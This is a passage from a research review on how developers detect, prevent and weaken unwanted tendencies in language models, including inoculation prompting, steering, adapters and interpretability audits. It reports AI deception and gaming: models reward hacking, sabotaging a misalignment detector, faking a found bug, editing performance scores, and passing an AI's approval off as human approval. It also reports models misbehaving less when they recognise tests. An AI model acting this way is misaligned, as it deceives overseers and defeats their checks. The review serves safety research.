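But the gaps also moved, by 0.04 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 0.05 for Gemma, 0.12 for Qwen and 0.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. A simple move towards the described behaviour cannot explain these shifts, because the models were trained on accurate rates. The shifts may be a side effect of fine-tuning, like the drift in Guo and colleagues' experiments. Blandfort and Pawar took all their training data from real behaviour, so there is no model trained on false rates to compare. They also report only the size of the shifts, not their direction, so it is unclear whether any unwanted tendency became weaker.

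Blandfort and Pawar found that models' descriptions of their own behaviour are mostly generic. Across twelve models and nine evaluations, these descriptions had an average correlation of 0.04 with what the models did. The models also reported lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for a typical AI system. Developers who want a description to use in training would therefore have to measure the model's behaviour rather than ask the model to describe it.

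### Telling a model in its prompt

No published experiment seems to compare true and false notes in the prompt, as in the hotel test, for a tendency that researchers have found in a real model.

The closest work is on language models used as judges, which grade other models' answers and have known biases, such as favouring answers that appeal to an authority. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) reports that naming and describing this bias in the prompt raised the accuracy of one judge, Gemma 4 26B, from 51.0% to 74.8%. The description was probably true of Gemma, given its low accuracy without it. However, the prompt presented the bias as a hazard of judging, not as a finding about Gemma. The comparison also did not include a prompt about an irrelevant bias, so any warning might have improved the judge's accuracy.

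In most cases, the judge did better when it gave a verdict, criticised that verdict for signs of the bias, and then judged again. This raised Gemma's accuracy from 76.4% to 91.6% on a test of bias towards long answers. The improvement may come from making the model apply the description to a particular decision.

Instructions to be unbiased have a poorer record. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to settle disputes in which one party was the user. It measured favouritism in logits, where a difference of 2.5 multiplies the odds of a verdict by about 12. Telling Qwen2.5-7B not to be sycophantic left a bias of more than 11 logits towards the user. The same instruction made GPT-4.1 overshoot, giving it a bias of 5.9 logits against the user. A test that counted only verdicts in the user's favour might have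 recorded this as a success. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that telling models to be neutral did little to reduce their preference for themselves. These failures do not show that telling a model about its bias would also fail, because an instruction to be unbiased doesn't tell the model that it has a bias.

Blandfort and Pawar put a real record of a model's behaviour in its prompt and asked it to predict what it would do in other situations, but they did not measure whether its behaviour changed. The model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with its behaviour, compared with 0.28 for a different model reading the same record. The models did no better with their own records than with another model's.

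Researchers could use the same records to test whether telling a model about its behaviour changes that behaviour. One of the evaluations measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. Researchers could rerun it with the model's own record in the prompt, and again with the record of a different model that behaves differently, presented as the model's own.

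## Explanations used while a model is being trained

The notes in the hotel test describe a bias that the assistant already has, but a developer can also describe a bias while the model is still being trained. Suppose the fine-tuning examples repeatedly direct customers to one hotel chain, and the developer notices but cannot easily replace them. She could add a sentence to every training prompt telling the assistant to favour that chain, then remove the sentence once training is over. In many experiments, instructions of this kind have kept most of the unwanted behaviour out of the finished model, although they might seem likely to reinforce it.

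A method that stops an objective from forming may not weaken one that has already formed, so prevention and weakening need different tests. To test prevention, researchers train two copies of a model on the same data, one with the explanation and one without, and compare them. To test weakening, they start with a model that already has the objective and measure its influence before and after using the explanation. Nearly all experiments that use explanations in training test prevention.

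### Spanish answers in capital letters

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the method on a toy problem in *Inoculation Prompting*. They rewrote the correct answers to short maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 learned both habits from these examples and showed them even in conversations unrelated to maths.

They then repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" at the start of every prompt, and tested the model without it. The model almost never answered in Spanish, but it often answered in capitalised English, although no training example contained an English answer. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with ordinary lettering.

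The researchers give exact figures for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. When the test prompt asked for helpful and concise answers, the model inoculated against Spanish answered in capitalised English 75% of the time, and the model inoculated against capitals answered in uncapitalised Spanish 96% of the time. A model trained without inoculation gave either kind of answer at most 2% of the time, because it usually answered in capitalised Spanish. When the test prompt asked only for a helpful assistant, the model inoculated against Spanish used capitalised English just 35% of the time, so even in the toy case the result depends on how researchers word the test prompt.

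The proposed mechanism is that the instruction leaves less for the weights to learn. Suppose the choice of language is a single decision, and the model chooses Spanish with probability p. The standard training loss for a Spanish answer is −log p, and the push it exerts on the model's score for Spanish is 1 − p. If p is 0.01, the push is 0.99, but if the instruction has already raised p to 0.95, the push is only 0.05 and the weights hardly need to change. The instruction does not account for the capitals, so training still has to build that habit into the weights.

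Tan and colleagues tested this by teaching Qwen an association it could not already have had. They trained it to write in Spanish when given the prompt "You are Bob" and in capitals when given "You are Alice", then used these sentences as inoculations. "You are Bob" worked about as well as an instruction that mentioned Spanish, while "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals. In a similar experiment with German, a sentence about Alice worked only if the model had already learned that Alice speaks German. This suggests that a sentence can work without describing the habit if the model has learned to associate the two.

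An explanation used during training can work even if it is false. A model that prefers owls can pass on this preference through lists of random numbers, a process called subliminal learning. GPT-4.1 named the owl as its favourite animal about 10% of the time before training on such lists and 25% afterwards. Instructions that mentioned owls prevented the increase, including one that told the model it hated them, but an instruction about loving birds did not. The researchers suspect that the model was learning to favour the word "owl". If they are right, a false explanation that contains the right word can work as well as a true one.

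### Stopping bad habits from spreading

The same researchers applied the method to emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples also misbehaves elsewhere. Their three datasets covered insecure code, harmless forms of cheating, and odd tastes in art and music. Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the broader misbehaviour in all three cases, but the models kept the narrow habit. One trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code without the instruction, but it mostly stopped giving malicious answers to unrelated questions.

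An instruction saying that the model's code often contains subtle errors worked well at preventing the misalignment. A placebo with almost the same wording, which said only that users often ask for code, did not prevent it. This control, similar to the false note in the hotel test, rules out the possibility that any extra text in the training prompt would have been enough. Small changes of wording also mattered, and calling the assistant "malicious" was considerably more effective than calling it "evil".

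Inoculation can also weaken a backdoor, a cue that makes an otherwise normal model misbehave. Tan and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code with a trigger phrase and 6,000 examples of secure code without it. The model became misaligned when it saw the trigger. They largely prevented this by telling the model during training that it was malicious only when the user's message contained "an unusual token". They had to suspect that a trigger existed, but they did not have to identify it or the poisoned examples. Calling the model malicious without mentioning a trigger was much less effective.

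A second group had been working on the same idea and adopted the name Tan suggested. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a base version of Qwen 2 7B entirely on reward hacks, solutions to programming problems that passed the visible test by hard-coding its answer. When the training prompts asked for code that would pass this test and fail others, the trained model cheated less and solved more problems properly. With two of the four such instructions they tried, it did better than it had before training, presumably because it learned how to write and format Python even from the hacks. Four unrelated instructions, such as one to avoid C#, worked much worse.

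Wichers and colleagues also inoculated models against sycophancy, toxic replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. They found that an instruction usually prevented a behaviour better if it had elicited that behaviour more strongly before training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. This fits the proposed mechanism. Their Qwen 2 experiment fits it less well, because none of the instructions made that model cheat before training, yet some still worked. Perhaps the model learned to follow instructions early in training, and the instruction could account for the cheating only after that.

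Inoculation also has practical limits. Developers must know which behaviour they want to prevent. In preliminary experiments on reward hacking and toxicity, the method seemed to become less effective with longer training. It can also be sensitive to small changes in wording. In the sycophancy experiment, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution were correct worked well, but telling it to "respond" as if the solution were correct worked far worse.

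### Permission and prohibition in Anthropic's training

Researchers at Anthropic tested the wording of training prompts in a more realistic setting, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. They gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate rewards, then trained it by reinforcement learning in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat and also misbehaved in other ways. It planned in its private reasoning to lie about its goals, and when the researchers asked it to help write code for their own safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

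Training prompts that prohibited reward hacking led to the most misalignment, while prompts that encouraged it led to far less. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that encouraging it in this way, known as inoculation, reduced the misalignment by 75% to 90%. A likely reason is that rewarding a model for cheating after a clear prohibition also rewards disobedience, whereas rewarding cheating that the prompt permits does not teach the model to disobey in general.

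Inoculation gave the model permission to reward hack as a way to contain the effects, but the model could still learn to reward hack. A developer would therefore have to measure reward hacking separately from effects such as sabotage. In a hypothetical case where the reward-hacking rate stayed at 60% while sabotage fell from 20% to 3%, inoculation would have prevented most of the sabotage without reducing reward hacking.

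People wrote all of these instructions after looking at the training data or the model's behaviour, not after reading its activations. Interpretability could still help if it revealed an objective that nobody had noticed in the data, since a developer could then describe that objective in the training prompts of the next model.

### Misbehaviour that returns with a cue

An inoculated model can appear aligned but still become misaligned under certain prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction telling the model it was malicious and evil. Harmless prompts, including one that described the model as truth-seeking, then brought back some of the misalignment. The same prompts did not cause misalignment in the original GPT-4.1 or in a version trained on secure code, so the misalignment came from the training on insecure code.

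In another experiment, researchers trained models on 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the models gave Hitler's name as their own in 31% of answers when the question had the same unusual format as the training examples. The researchers trained ten more models under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without it, seven of the ten used the name at most 1% of the time. Restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%. A prompt that told the model *never* to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back in many runs. Results varied widely between runs, however. A different inoculation suppressed the persona every time unless the test prompt closely resembled that inoculation.

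By the hotel test, the bad examples would have almost no influence under one prompt and a large influence under another. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that training can fit bad examples either by changing how the model behaves in general or by teaching it to behave badly in certain contexts. Inoculation reduces the general change, but it also gives the model a conspicuous context to associate with the bad behaviour.

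An inoculated model gives fewer misaligned answers under the original instruction when it was trained on its own answers. In a test with deliberately false answers to trivia questions, GPT-4.1 did so 21.6% of the time after training on another model's answers and 11.6% after training on its own. Including written reasoning in the training examples also lowered the rate. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was 18.4% after training on answers from a model that did not reason, and 3.1% after training on answers with their full reasoning. These differences may partly explain why inoculation worked well for Anthropic, whose model generated its own answers and reasoned before giving them.

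Other variants have the same weakness. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applies inoculation earlier in training and marks the unwanted material with an invented word. A test prompt containing that word raised measured misalignment from 0.21 to 0.51 on scenarios similar to the training data, and negating the prompt often failed to prevent this. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes inoculating only some of the data. When prompts did not ask for the unwanted traits, the traits appeared less than with ordinary inoculation in all 36 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in 33.

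Developers cannot test every prompt, so it would help to know which ones are risky. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) used activations to predict which prompts would bring back misaligned behaviour. They inoculated Qwen2.5-7B against five kinds of bad advice. The models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time when told they were malicious. Some of the models' misaligned answers to the malicious prompt may be plain obedience, since it asks for malice, but less direct prompts also raised the rate.

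For each test prompt, Kwon and colleagues recorded the model's activations just before it began to answer and compared them with its average activations on the inoculated training examples. The more similar they were, the more misalignment the prompt tended to cause, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Similarity between the texts of the prompts predicted misalignment less well, with a correlation of 0.67. In a version of the capital-letters task, the correlation was 0.90 for activations and −0.24 for texts, so choosing prompts by their wording would have been slightly worse than choosing them at random. The researchers did not test whether changing the activations changed the misalignment, though a developer who wants to find risky prompts needs a good predictor more than a proven cause. They also studied only two behaviours in two sizes of Qwen.

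### An adapter in place of an instruction

An instruction cannot supply a trait that the model refuses to show or does not yet have. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replace it with a small set of added weights. They proceed as follows:

1. They train one adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait.
2. They freeze this adapter, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on data that show both the wanted and the unwanted trait.
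3. They throw the first adapter away and keep the second.

The first adapter serves the same purpose as the instruction. It already produces the unwanted trait, so training pushes the second adapter less strongly towards that trait.

In one test, the training answers were in French that the researchers had encoded by shifting each letter. They wanted the model to learn French but not the cipher. Inoculation prompting failed because the model could not use the cipher on request, so instructing it to do so had little effect. With an inoculation adapter, the model learned to answer in French and did not reliably learn the cipher, although it never saw an unencoded French word in training. The adapters also suppressed hate speech in a model that refused to produce it when instructed.

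Removing the first adapter should remove the context that the unwanted trait might become attached to. To check this, Riché and colleagues tried prompts that negated the inoculation instruction, copied its structure, shared its keywords or referred to the subject of the training data. In three sets of experiments, they found no new backdoors from the simplest adapter but several strong ones from inoculation prompting. An automated search through long conversations also found none from the simplest adapter, though the researchers call this weak evidence. Versions that learned when to apply the adapter kept more of the wanted trait but also created some new backdoors.

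Two controls support the proposed mechanism. A frozen adapter with random weights of the same overall size made almost no difference, and one carrying an unrelated trait was much less effective than the right one. The size of the advantage over other methods is uncertain because the averages over nine experiments have wide confidence intervals.

To use an inoculation adapter, someone has to recognise the trait and collect examples of it, but they do not have to explain it in words, locate it in the network or understand how the model produces it.

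### Adding or removing a feature during training

Two other methods do use a feature that researchers have located. In preventative steering, researchers add the persona vector for an unwanted trait during training, which steers the model *towards* the trait, and stop adding it afterwards:

h′ = h + α × e

Here h is the model's activation at some layer, e is the vector for the unwanted trait and α is the steering strength. Suppose the training data fit best when the activation has a reading of 7 for malice, and the model's own reading is 0. If researchers add 5 during training, the weights only have to add the remaining 2. When the steering is removed after training, the reading is 2 instead of 7. Real networks don't follow this arithmetic exactly, but the logic is the same as with an instruction or an adapter.

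Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes the opposite approach. Researchers choose directions that represent unwanted concepts and remove them from the activations throughout fine-tuning. For a single direction d of length 1, later layers receive

h′ = h − (h · d) d

In the earlier example, removing the direction from (5, 5, 1) left (0.8, −0.6, 1). If a change in the weights raised the reading from 7 to 9, later layers would still receive (0.8, −0.6, 1), and the model's answer would not change. Under ablation, strengthening the concept at that point therefore does not help the model fit the data. Steering instead supplies the trait, so the model can fit the data without learning it.

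Both methods depend on having the right direction. If the training data produce a habit that works through some other feature, neither supplying nor removing the chosen direction will prevent it. In Riché and colleagues' experiments, concept ablation was worse on average than preventative steering and inoculation prompting at suppressing the unwanted trait while keeping the wanted one. It did slightly better than inoculation prompting on traits that instructions could not elicit, and steering prevented two of the three such traits. The researchers were proposing a rival method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

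### Compared with methods that interpret nothing

Such a comparison exists for steering and inoculation prompting, but not for concept ablation. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. They tried several defences, including two that use neither a description nor a located feature.

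The first is a penalty for drifting from the original model's output probabilities, like the one Guo and colleagues used. The second adds ordinary, harmless examples equal to 5% of the training data's size. The most successful version of this selects the examples that best distinguish the original model from misaligned ones. The researchers measured the loss of each harmless answer, which is higher when a model gives the answer a lower probability, and scored the answer by the relative difference in loss between the original model and several misaligned models. An answer with a loss of 1.0 under the original model and 1.5 under the misaligned ones would score about 0.5. They kept the highest-scoring examples but left out refusals, which had made the model less coherent.

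The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions after each kind of training.

| Defence during training | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 25.3 | 19.8 | 26.3 |
| Inoculation prompt | 1.9 | 16.5 | 9.8 | 17.9 |
| Persona vector | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Penalty for changed outputs | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Selected harmless examples | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

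The persona vector reduced misalignment by an average of 96.6%, and the selected examples reduced it by 94.3%. Each figure in the table comes from a single training run, so this gap is too small to favour either method. At least on these questions, developers could prevent almost all of the misalignment without interpreting the model.

Inoculation prompting produced a surprisingly small average reduction of about 42%. Kwon and colleagues reported a rate of 1.2% for inoculated models of the same size, using some of the same data. Their learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights, was ten times smaller, so their models may have had less opportunity to become misaligned.

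The defences differ more in what else they prevent. The persona vector cut the rate of harmful answers to legal questions, the subject of the bad advice, from 22.7% to 3.9%, while the selected examples cut it only to 21.7%. Kaczér and colleagues consider this a drawback of the persona vector because they want customers to be able to train a model on narrow tasks they choose. A developer who had included the bad advice by accident would welcome the reduction.

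The penalty for changed outputs can also stop a model from learning legitimate new things. In one task, the researchers swapped the meanings of arithmetic symbols, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. The model scored at most 1% on the three versions with swapped symbols when trained with the penalty. It scored between 32% and 39% with the persona vector, as well as it did with no defence. Knowing which trait to prevent helped here, because the researchers did not have to discourage every large change.

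In reinforcement learning, the persona vector greatly reduced accuracy on maths problems. Ordinary training raised a smaller Qwen model's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7%. With a weak persona vector, accuracy stayed at 66.0%, and with a stronger one it fell to 38.3%. Accuracy reached 91.3% when 5% harmless data was mixed in, and 91.0% with inoculation prompting. Steering may be more disruptive in reinforcement learning because the model has to write its own solutions while researchers push its activations towards malice, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning it trains on answers somebody else has written.

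Methods that don't use interpretation can also leave misbehaviour that reappears when a prompt contains a certain cue. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations. At most 0.4% of its answers to ordinary prompts were misaligned, but the rate was 22.3% when they asked it to put its answers in a programming template. Kaczér and colleagues' general questions might miss this kind of misbehaviour, so we do not know whether the ranking in the table would stay the same after a search for such cues.

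Harmless data worked better as a treatment for a model that was already misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues first trained GPT-4o only on insecure code, then on 10,000 harmless conversations. After this, the programming template produced misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times the rate under ordinary prompts, so a small trace of the earlier training remained. The experiment is a rare test of weakening misalignment rather than preventing it, and it required no explanation of what the model had learned. It also suggests that a developer may do better to add harmless data after the bad data than to mix the two, although the amounts of data differed.

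### Training the answer to a question nobody asks

In counterfactual reflection training, Anthropic's researchers made a model more honest by teaching it what to say if someone interrupted it to ask about its principles. If the words a model is ready to say (those in its J-space) also influence its reasoning, then training it to give a good answer about honesty could lead it to consider honesty during tasks where it never has to give that answer. Unlike inoculation, which tries to stop a bad tendency from forming, this method tries to strengthen a good one. A model might become more honest because the new principle competes with an older objective, in which case the older objective remains available whenever the model does not think of the principle.

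Researchers would separate the effect of the reflections' content from the effect of extra training by comparing the model with a copy trained on equally long reflections about something else, such as writing style. They could then remove the representations of honesty from the J-space and see whether the improvement disappeared. To learn whether the method weakens a learned objective, they would have to apply it to a model with a known objective, such as the hotel bias, and measure that objective's influence on bookings where the question of principles would not normally arise.

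### Whether to train on the reading itself

In all these methods, researchers use what they know to change the prompts, the data or the activations. They do not reward the model for having activations that look good to an interpretability tool. A more direct approach would be to add the tool's reading to the training loss:

L = task error + λ × r

The loss is the task error plus λr, where r is a probe's reading of an unwanted goal and λ sets how much that reading counts. If the task error is 2, the reading is 7 and λ is 0.1, the loss is 2.7, and training can lower it by improving the answers or by lowering the reading. This method is attractive because the developer would not need to wait for the goal to show up in behaviour.

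Critics say that such training may teach the model to keep the goal and hide it from the tool. Many safety researchers therefore prefer to leave interpretability out of the training loss and use it only to check the trained model.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has argued that the idea could work under certain conditions. The objection is strongest when the penalty can change the same part of the network that the probe reads. Suppose one part of a system learned to represent the world purely by predicting what happens next, and another part learned to choose actions. If the penalty could change only the second part, training would have no direct way to alter how the first part represented a goal. Current language models do not have cleanly separated parts like these, because the same weights help to represent a situation and to choose the response. To separate them, developers would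 have to freeze some of the weights or design the system differently.

Kaczér and colleagues tried a cruder penalty, which discouraged the model's activations from moving away from the original model's without interpreting what they represented. It had almost no effect on misalignment. After training on bad legal advice, the misalignment rate was 26.8% with the penalty and 25.3% without it. A penalty on a well-chosen feature might do better, but this result suggests that controlling activations won't necessarily change behaviour.

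If developers train on a reading, they can no longer use it as evidence that the goal has lost influence, because training has directly lowered the reading. They would need to measure the model's behaviour instead, using varied prompts, including some that resemble the training data. Kwon and colleagues' similarity measure could help them choose those prompts, provided they also kept it out of the training loss.

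## What interpretation has changed in released models

Anthropic has published several cases in which its researchers examined the internals of a Claude model before releasing it. Nobody planted an objective in these models, so whatever the researchers found came from ordinary training. To show that interpretation weakened a tendency, a developer would have to find the tendency, act on the finding, and show that this action changed the model's behaviour. In the cases below, the evidence that researchers found a tendency is much stronger than the evidence that they acted on it or that their action changed the behaviour.

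### Replies in the wrong language

Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined these versions with natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into short passages of text. In one conversation, the autoencoder's text referred to Russian before the word "vodka", the first plausible cue in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

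The researchers then studied five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the autoencoder's text referred to the eventual language well before the model used it, and hardly ever to any other foreign language. The model seemed to keep treating the user's real language as something other than English. The researchers suspected that some fine-tuning examples were faulty, with the prompt translated into English but the answer left in the original language. Such examples would teach a model to guess the original language from faint traces left in the translation. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

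In this case, reading the activations clearly helped, because it showed the researchers what kind of error to look for in a very large body of data. The data then confirmed their guess independently of the autoencoder. But the paper stops at the faulty examples and doesn't report how often the model switched languages before and after any repair. Even if the released model never switches languages, further training might have removed the habit without the repair.

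### Thoughts about a grader

During training, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a task that prohibited macros (shorthand that expands into longer code). It used one and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. According to the autoencoder's text, the model was reasoning about someone who would grade the task and treating the line as a way to mislead them, though nothing it wrote mentioned a grader.

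If this reading is right, the model needs a grader that is harder to fool, whereas a model that had lost track of the instruction might need practice at following long prompts. The paper presents a single transcript and does not report whether anyone changed the grader or how often the model cheated afterwards. The researchers also did not edit the model's representation of the grader in this transcript to see whether it would stop cheating.

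Examining a model's internals can also make its behaviour look less deceptive. In one test, researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and a tool rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy, which could look like deliberate concealment. The autoencoder's text suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool. The text mentioned deception only at the misreported answer, not in the words before it. The researchers checked this with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature contributes to a particular output, and found that the earlier calculation had outweighed the tool's result. They concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

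*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a similar case, examined with the Jacobian lens, which lists the words a model is poised to output. The lens showed "hiding" before the tool had returned its wrong answer. The researchers attribute the word to the system prompt's description of the tool's outputs as private, though an auditor might take it as a sign of a plan to deceive.

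Other cases from the Opus 4.6 audit are harder to excuse. When the model failed to find a bug in some software, it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed course, and "fake" before it had written anything about deception. When the model edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system, the lens showed "manipulation". In a third case, the model had a second AI agent approve its action and then passed this off as human approval, while the lens showed "fake" and "fraud".

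In each case, the model went ahead although it apparently represented what it was doing as dishonest. Anthropic reports something similar about Claude Mythos 5 in its June 2026 system card, the document it publishes about a model's tests. The model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and the company's interpretability analyses indicate that it is aware at the time that they are transgressive. Such awareness evidently doesn't always stop a model. These cases can't show how often it does, because auditors chose them for the bad behaviour. Auditors are less likely to notice when a model represents an action as fraudulent and therefore doesn't take it.

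### Recognising a test without saying so

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. In one run of a blackmail test like the one given to Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail anyone and wrote nothing about a test, but the autoencoder's text described the situation as "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had the autoencoder describe the model's activations at 50 random points in each transcript. They counted a transcript as showing evaluation awareness if a grading model found a reference to a test in any of the 50 descriptions. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports a rate of 16% for a test of destructive actions during coding, although the model never mentioned being tested. The rate was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a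 set of programming problems, and below 1% for conversations with real users.

These percentages do not measure how strongly the model suspected a test. A transcript counts if the grader flags even one of its 50 descriptions, so a grader that wrongly flagged one description in 1,000 would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts. The low rate for real conversations suggests the grader made fewer mistakes than that. The method can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, it detected awareness less often than the model openly mentioned a test, because 50 points can easily miss a short remark in a long answer.

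The researchers had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more realistic. For example, Claude turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made. The measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all eleven evaluations. The researchers plan to include the measure in future audits, which would change how Anthropic tests its models and how far it trusts a good score, but not the models themselves.

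### What happened when Anthropic suppressed the awareness

Researchers can estimate how much evaluation awareness influences behaviour by subtracting the model's internal representation of it while the model runs. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes such a test on 100 honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave when it seems unlikely to be caught. Without the subtraction, the model mentioned being tested in over 80% of the scenarios and misbehaved in none.

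The researchers obtained some of their directions from a sparse autoencoder and others by contrasting pairs of prompts. One pair contrasted a description of an AI being tested in a simulated conversation with a description of an AI talking to a user. Subtracting any of the directions made the model mention tests less often. Subtracting some of them also made it misbehave, in at most 8–9% of scenarios. In one scenario, the model had shared a company's techniques with outsiders and could delete the evidence before a compliance check. It refused to do so without steering, but deleted the files when the researchers subtracted the direction derived from the two prompts described above.

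As a control, the researchers subtracted ten random features at the same strength. Doing so reduced mentions of tests less and never caused misbehaviour, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation. They could not rule out that their directions combined evaluation awareness with something else, such as ethical behaviour, though neither the prompts nor the features appeared to refer to it.

The influence of the most effective directions, calculated as for the hotel assistant, is 0% − 8%, or about −8 percentage points. It is negative because the awareness was preventing misbehaviour. Ablating words such as "fake" from the J-space, as described earlier, gave a similar figure for the same model in the blackmail test, about −7 points.

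The influence varied widely between tests. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, suppressing the model's awareness of being tested raised misbehaviour from zero to a few percent. In a test about financial crimes, where the model mentioned being tested only 10% of the time, misbehaviour stayed at zero. In longer audits with an AI investigator, the steered model also behaved worse, mostly by going along with harmful instructions. It did not start to pursue harmful goals of its own, so this is weak evidence that the awareness had been restraining a hidden objective.

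Anthropic points out that even with steering, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved no more often in the honeypots than the earlier Claude Sonnet 4, whose rate was about 11%. This is somewhat reassuring, but the steered model misbehaved in 9 of 100 cases, which is compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 16%, so the test cannot show that it was better than Sonnet 4. An earlier training version of Sonnet 4.5 reacted more strongly to the steering and sometimes misbehaved more than Sonnet 4. Anthropic infers that later training improved the model's behaviour partly through evaluation awareness and partly in other ways.

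A feature can also have a large effect when steered but explain little of the model's ordinary behaviour. The researchers tested whether the activity of four awareness features predicted which of 1,000 unsteered answers from the earlier version were misaligned. Among answers that did not mention a test, the features predicted misalignment only slightly better than chance.

Results for later models were broadly similar. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing evaluation awareness in that model modestly increased misuse and cooperation with harmful system prompts, with limited effects on other tests. Anthropic suggested that the model might be more willing to assist misuse in real life than in tests, or that suspecting a test might be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case this suspicion would also help it do so in real life. The autoencoder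 results slightly favour the first interpretation, because measured awareness was low even in real conversations that Anthropic had flagged as harmful. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more than earlier models did, but that this awareness has had "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

This steering made the models behave worse, so it was not a fix. Anthropic learned from it that a perfect score on a honeypot test was partly due to the test being unrealistic, and called for more realistic tests.

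### A model that marks the tests it recognises

Nobody can check whether Claude really recognised a particular prompt as a test. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) built a model for which this can be checked. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 documents about X100, a fictional family of models that print "§" whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained the model to stop discussing tests or the symbol in its reasoning, while still printing the symbol in its answers.

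The table shows how often, in percent, the model printed the symbol on four sets of prompts. MMLU contains exam questions, BBH reasoning problems, HarmBench harmful requests, and WildChat real conversations. In every condition, the system prompt told the model it was an X100.

| Condition | MMLU | BBH | HarmBench | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further change | 99.7 | 63.2 | 5.0 | 14.8 |
| Steered towards evaluation | 99.9 | 62.6 | 40.8 | 37.5 |
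| Steered towards deployment | 90.6 | 37.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Told that this is an evaluation | 99.9 | 83.3 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Told that this is not an evaluation | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Steering moved the symbol in the expected direction in most cases, which supports using such directions to test influence. But it had much less effect than a sentence in the prompt. On the exam questions, steering towards deployment left the rate at 90.6%, while telling the model that it was not being evaluated reduced the rate almost to zero. If steering also leaves much of Claude's evaluation awareness in place, Anthropic's experiments underestimated how much that awareness restrains misbehaviour.

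Donnelly and colleagues also tested whether interpretability tools could predict the symbol before the model printed it. They scored each tool by how often it ranked a random run with the symbol above a random run without it, so guessing would score 0.5. At the most informative position, just before the model began its reasoning, the best linear probe had a median score of 0.661 across four sets of prompts. The best version of the Jacobian lens scored 0.717, and the best activation oracle 0.632. These scores are probably inflated, because the researchers tried many versions of each tool and even the best did little better than chance on some prompts.

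The direction used for steering in the table could change whether the model printed the symbol but could not predict it, with a median score of only 0.485 as a probe. Hase and colleagues similarly found that knowing which layers carried a fact did not help to choose which layer to edit. A developer with a direction that steers evaluation awareness well should not assume that the same direction can be used to monitor it.

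The comparison with Claude has limits. The model mostly responded to prompts that look like exam questions and rarely to the suspicious intent behind a request, which may be the cue that reveals a honeypot. The researchers had also built all the tools on the original Qwen, and the extra training may have changed how the model represents a test. They did not test natural language autoencoders, so how reliably these detect awareness in a single conversation remains unknown. The measured outcome is a harmless symbol that the model learned to print, so the experiment cannot show how recognising a test affects misbehaviour.

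### From a reading to a training method

Anthropic researchers got the idea for counterfactual reflection training from their interpretability work on the J-space. The training made Claude Haiku 4.5 measurably more honest. They used 10,000 task prompts from Anthropic's reinforcement learning environments.

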